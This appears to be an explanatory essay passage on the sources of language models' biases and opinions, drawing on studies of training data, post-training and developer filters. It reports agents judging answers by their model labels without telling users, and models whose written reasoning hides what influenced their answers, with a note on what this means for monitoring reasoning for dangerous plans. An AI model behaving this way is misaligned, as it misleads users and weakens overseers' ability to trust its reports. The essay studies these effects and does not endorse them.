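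Agentic Grading tests models as judges of other models' work. A coding agent receives a spreadsheet with four answers to each question and picks the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributes them at random to four different models. A fair judge would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured GPT-4o on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also preferred the labels of more capable models, which may be a shortcut rather than loyalty. In 500 runs per agent, neither told the user that it had considered the labels. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, which had to be told to load only the questions and answers.

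Betley and colleagues point out that these results are a poor basis for ranking models. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus models, which probably makes Claude look worse. When they began with a GPT model instead, they found a task on which GPT-5.5 was biased and Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at their highest reasoning setting, were not. Asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate conversation. A model may also score low only because it lacks the preference in question. Many of the effects are small, none of the tasks involves high stakes, and newer models were generally less biased than older ones.

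### Hints, irrelevant steps and hard problems

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found that models changed their answers in response to hints or other biasing features in the prompt without mentioning these influences in their written reasoning. Newer models often ignore such hints, so the test has become less informative. Betley and colleagues note that OpenAI still found unfaithful reasoning in GPT-5.5 when a hint did affect the answer.

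Other experiments have tested whether the content of the written steps matters at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment from the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Replacing a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not degrade its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution. In a separate study of open models, between 30% and 60% of their reasoning steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati compares written reasoning to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind.

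However, a model may have to write down the relevant steps to solve a sufficiently hard problem, because a single forward pass can do only so much. The experiments on combining facts support this: several models could join two invented facts only when they wrote out the one in between. Meaningless text can also help, as when a list of numbers raised Gemini's scores, but the model can't use it to record a partial result that the next step needs. Kambhampati's finding therefore shows that a model can do well on one kind of task regardless of what its steps contain, but it may not extend to long calculations or proofs. The researchers *Quanta* interviewed also accepted that results from small open models may not apply to the strongest ones.

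In the giraffe example, the same written reasoning can be both necessary and misleading. Opus probably did use the multiplication it wrote down, and a reader can check that its final answer follows from 300 spots and 120,000 giraffes. But the written reasoning is unreliable about why the model chose 300. Reasoning like this may be very useful to someone monitoring a model for dangerous plans, because a complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing it down. A preference that only affects which of several plausible figures the model picks needs no written steps, so it can easily go unrecorded.

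### Opinions in the training text

The number of spots on a giraffe is a matter of fact, but a model needs values as well as facts to answer questions about immigration or abortion. Someone might argue that its political and moral opinions follow from the evidence because it has learned from so much of what people have written. That would be true only if the opinions came from the training text and the text supported them.

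There is some evidence that models' political positions come from their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled training documents from three families of open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. On eight broad policy issues, the balance of opinion in the pretraining text of one model, OLMo 3, correlated with the base model's positions at about 0.9. Post-training kept the positions on the same side and mostly made them stronger. The post-training documents were more one-sided, with ratios of about 6.3 and 4.5 to 1.

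The correlation is imprecise because it covers only eight issues, and it doesn't show that changing the documents would change the opinions. But we would expect it, because the training loss rewards a base model for matching how often its documents argue for a policy, regardless of how good the arguments are.

A different experiment gives more direct support to the view that the evidence itself favours one side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones, using data with the few political examples removed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones on the same topics. The difference was clear on climate, energy and labour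 unions, but on taxation and the death penalty the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause. Part of the disagreement over climate is factual, so a model trained to prefer truth might reasonably favour one side. It is much harder to see how facts from science quizzes and Wikipedia could settle how much power unions should have. The reward models may have relied on associations from pretraining between accurate writing and certain political views, which would not show which policies are right.

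### Opinions added by post-training

Two models with the same pretraining can end up with different opinions, and the pretraining text can't explain that difference. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of the same base models that were post-trained on different datasets, including WildChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which consists of artificial instructions and answers. After training on WildChat, a small Llama 3 model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration than before, and this shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training. After training on Alpaca, the model was about as likely to be neutral as before, but 15 points more likely to express support for immigration.

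Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models from seven developers with their post-trained versions. They wrote short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names, so a model that judged only the events should have favoured neither. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral towards China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

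In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its developer's home country or region. All three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it, although only Qwen ended up clearly favourable. Six out of seven could be chance, and the models were small. The researchers can't rule out that the base models had preferences their questions failed to bring out. They also don't know whether any developer intended the result, since training for helpfulness or safety could have caused it as a side effect.

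In a further test, Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones. This left Qwen little evidence to reason from, since no document could have described how these countries behave. Its preference followed the sound of the names. It favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and its least favoured was Bretherland, which sounds English.

Ceron and colleagues found political positions already present in a base model, while most of Bladon and Bent's base models were close to neutral. These findings may not conflict, because the studies asked about different things, and a model could absorb a common opinion about welfare from its text without a settled preference between countries. Base models also answer such questions erratically, which may be why a 2023 study that Fulay and colleagues cite found that base models leaned further right and moved left with fine-tuning, whereas OLMo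 3 leaned left from the start.

Post-training can also make a model decline to take sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers to political questions rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model, from zero to 11.4% in a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model. A neutral answer may reflect only what the developer rewarded, not evenly balanced evidence. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) looked for five patterns of internal activity associated with political content in one model. Some appeared when the base model read political prompts, but none appeared in the post-trained version on any of 84 prompts. This evidence is limited because the researchers identified the patterns by reading examples, and one pattern also appeared in response to a question about a healthy breakfast.

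Moral judgments seem to have a similar mixture of origins. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent distinctions between kinds of moral concern, and that post-training rearranges these representations. How a model uses these distinctions depends more on its developer. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama more inclined to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less so. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differ in their moral priorities from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. If models were all drawing a single moral conclusion from their training text, we would expect the more capable ones to converge.

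Training a model on an unrelated subject can change its political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, models fine-tuned to prefer certain sports teams became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. This was most likely because they had learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. Team preferences have no bearing on either issue, so neither change could be a response to evidence.

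Developers can also change a model's answers after training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) lists instructions on how to handle political questions, classifiers that block some requests, and filters that alter an answer before the user sees it. These methods don't change the model's weights, so the same model can give different political answers in two products. A user can't tell from the reply alone whether its position came from the training text, post-training or an instruction added later.
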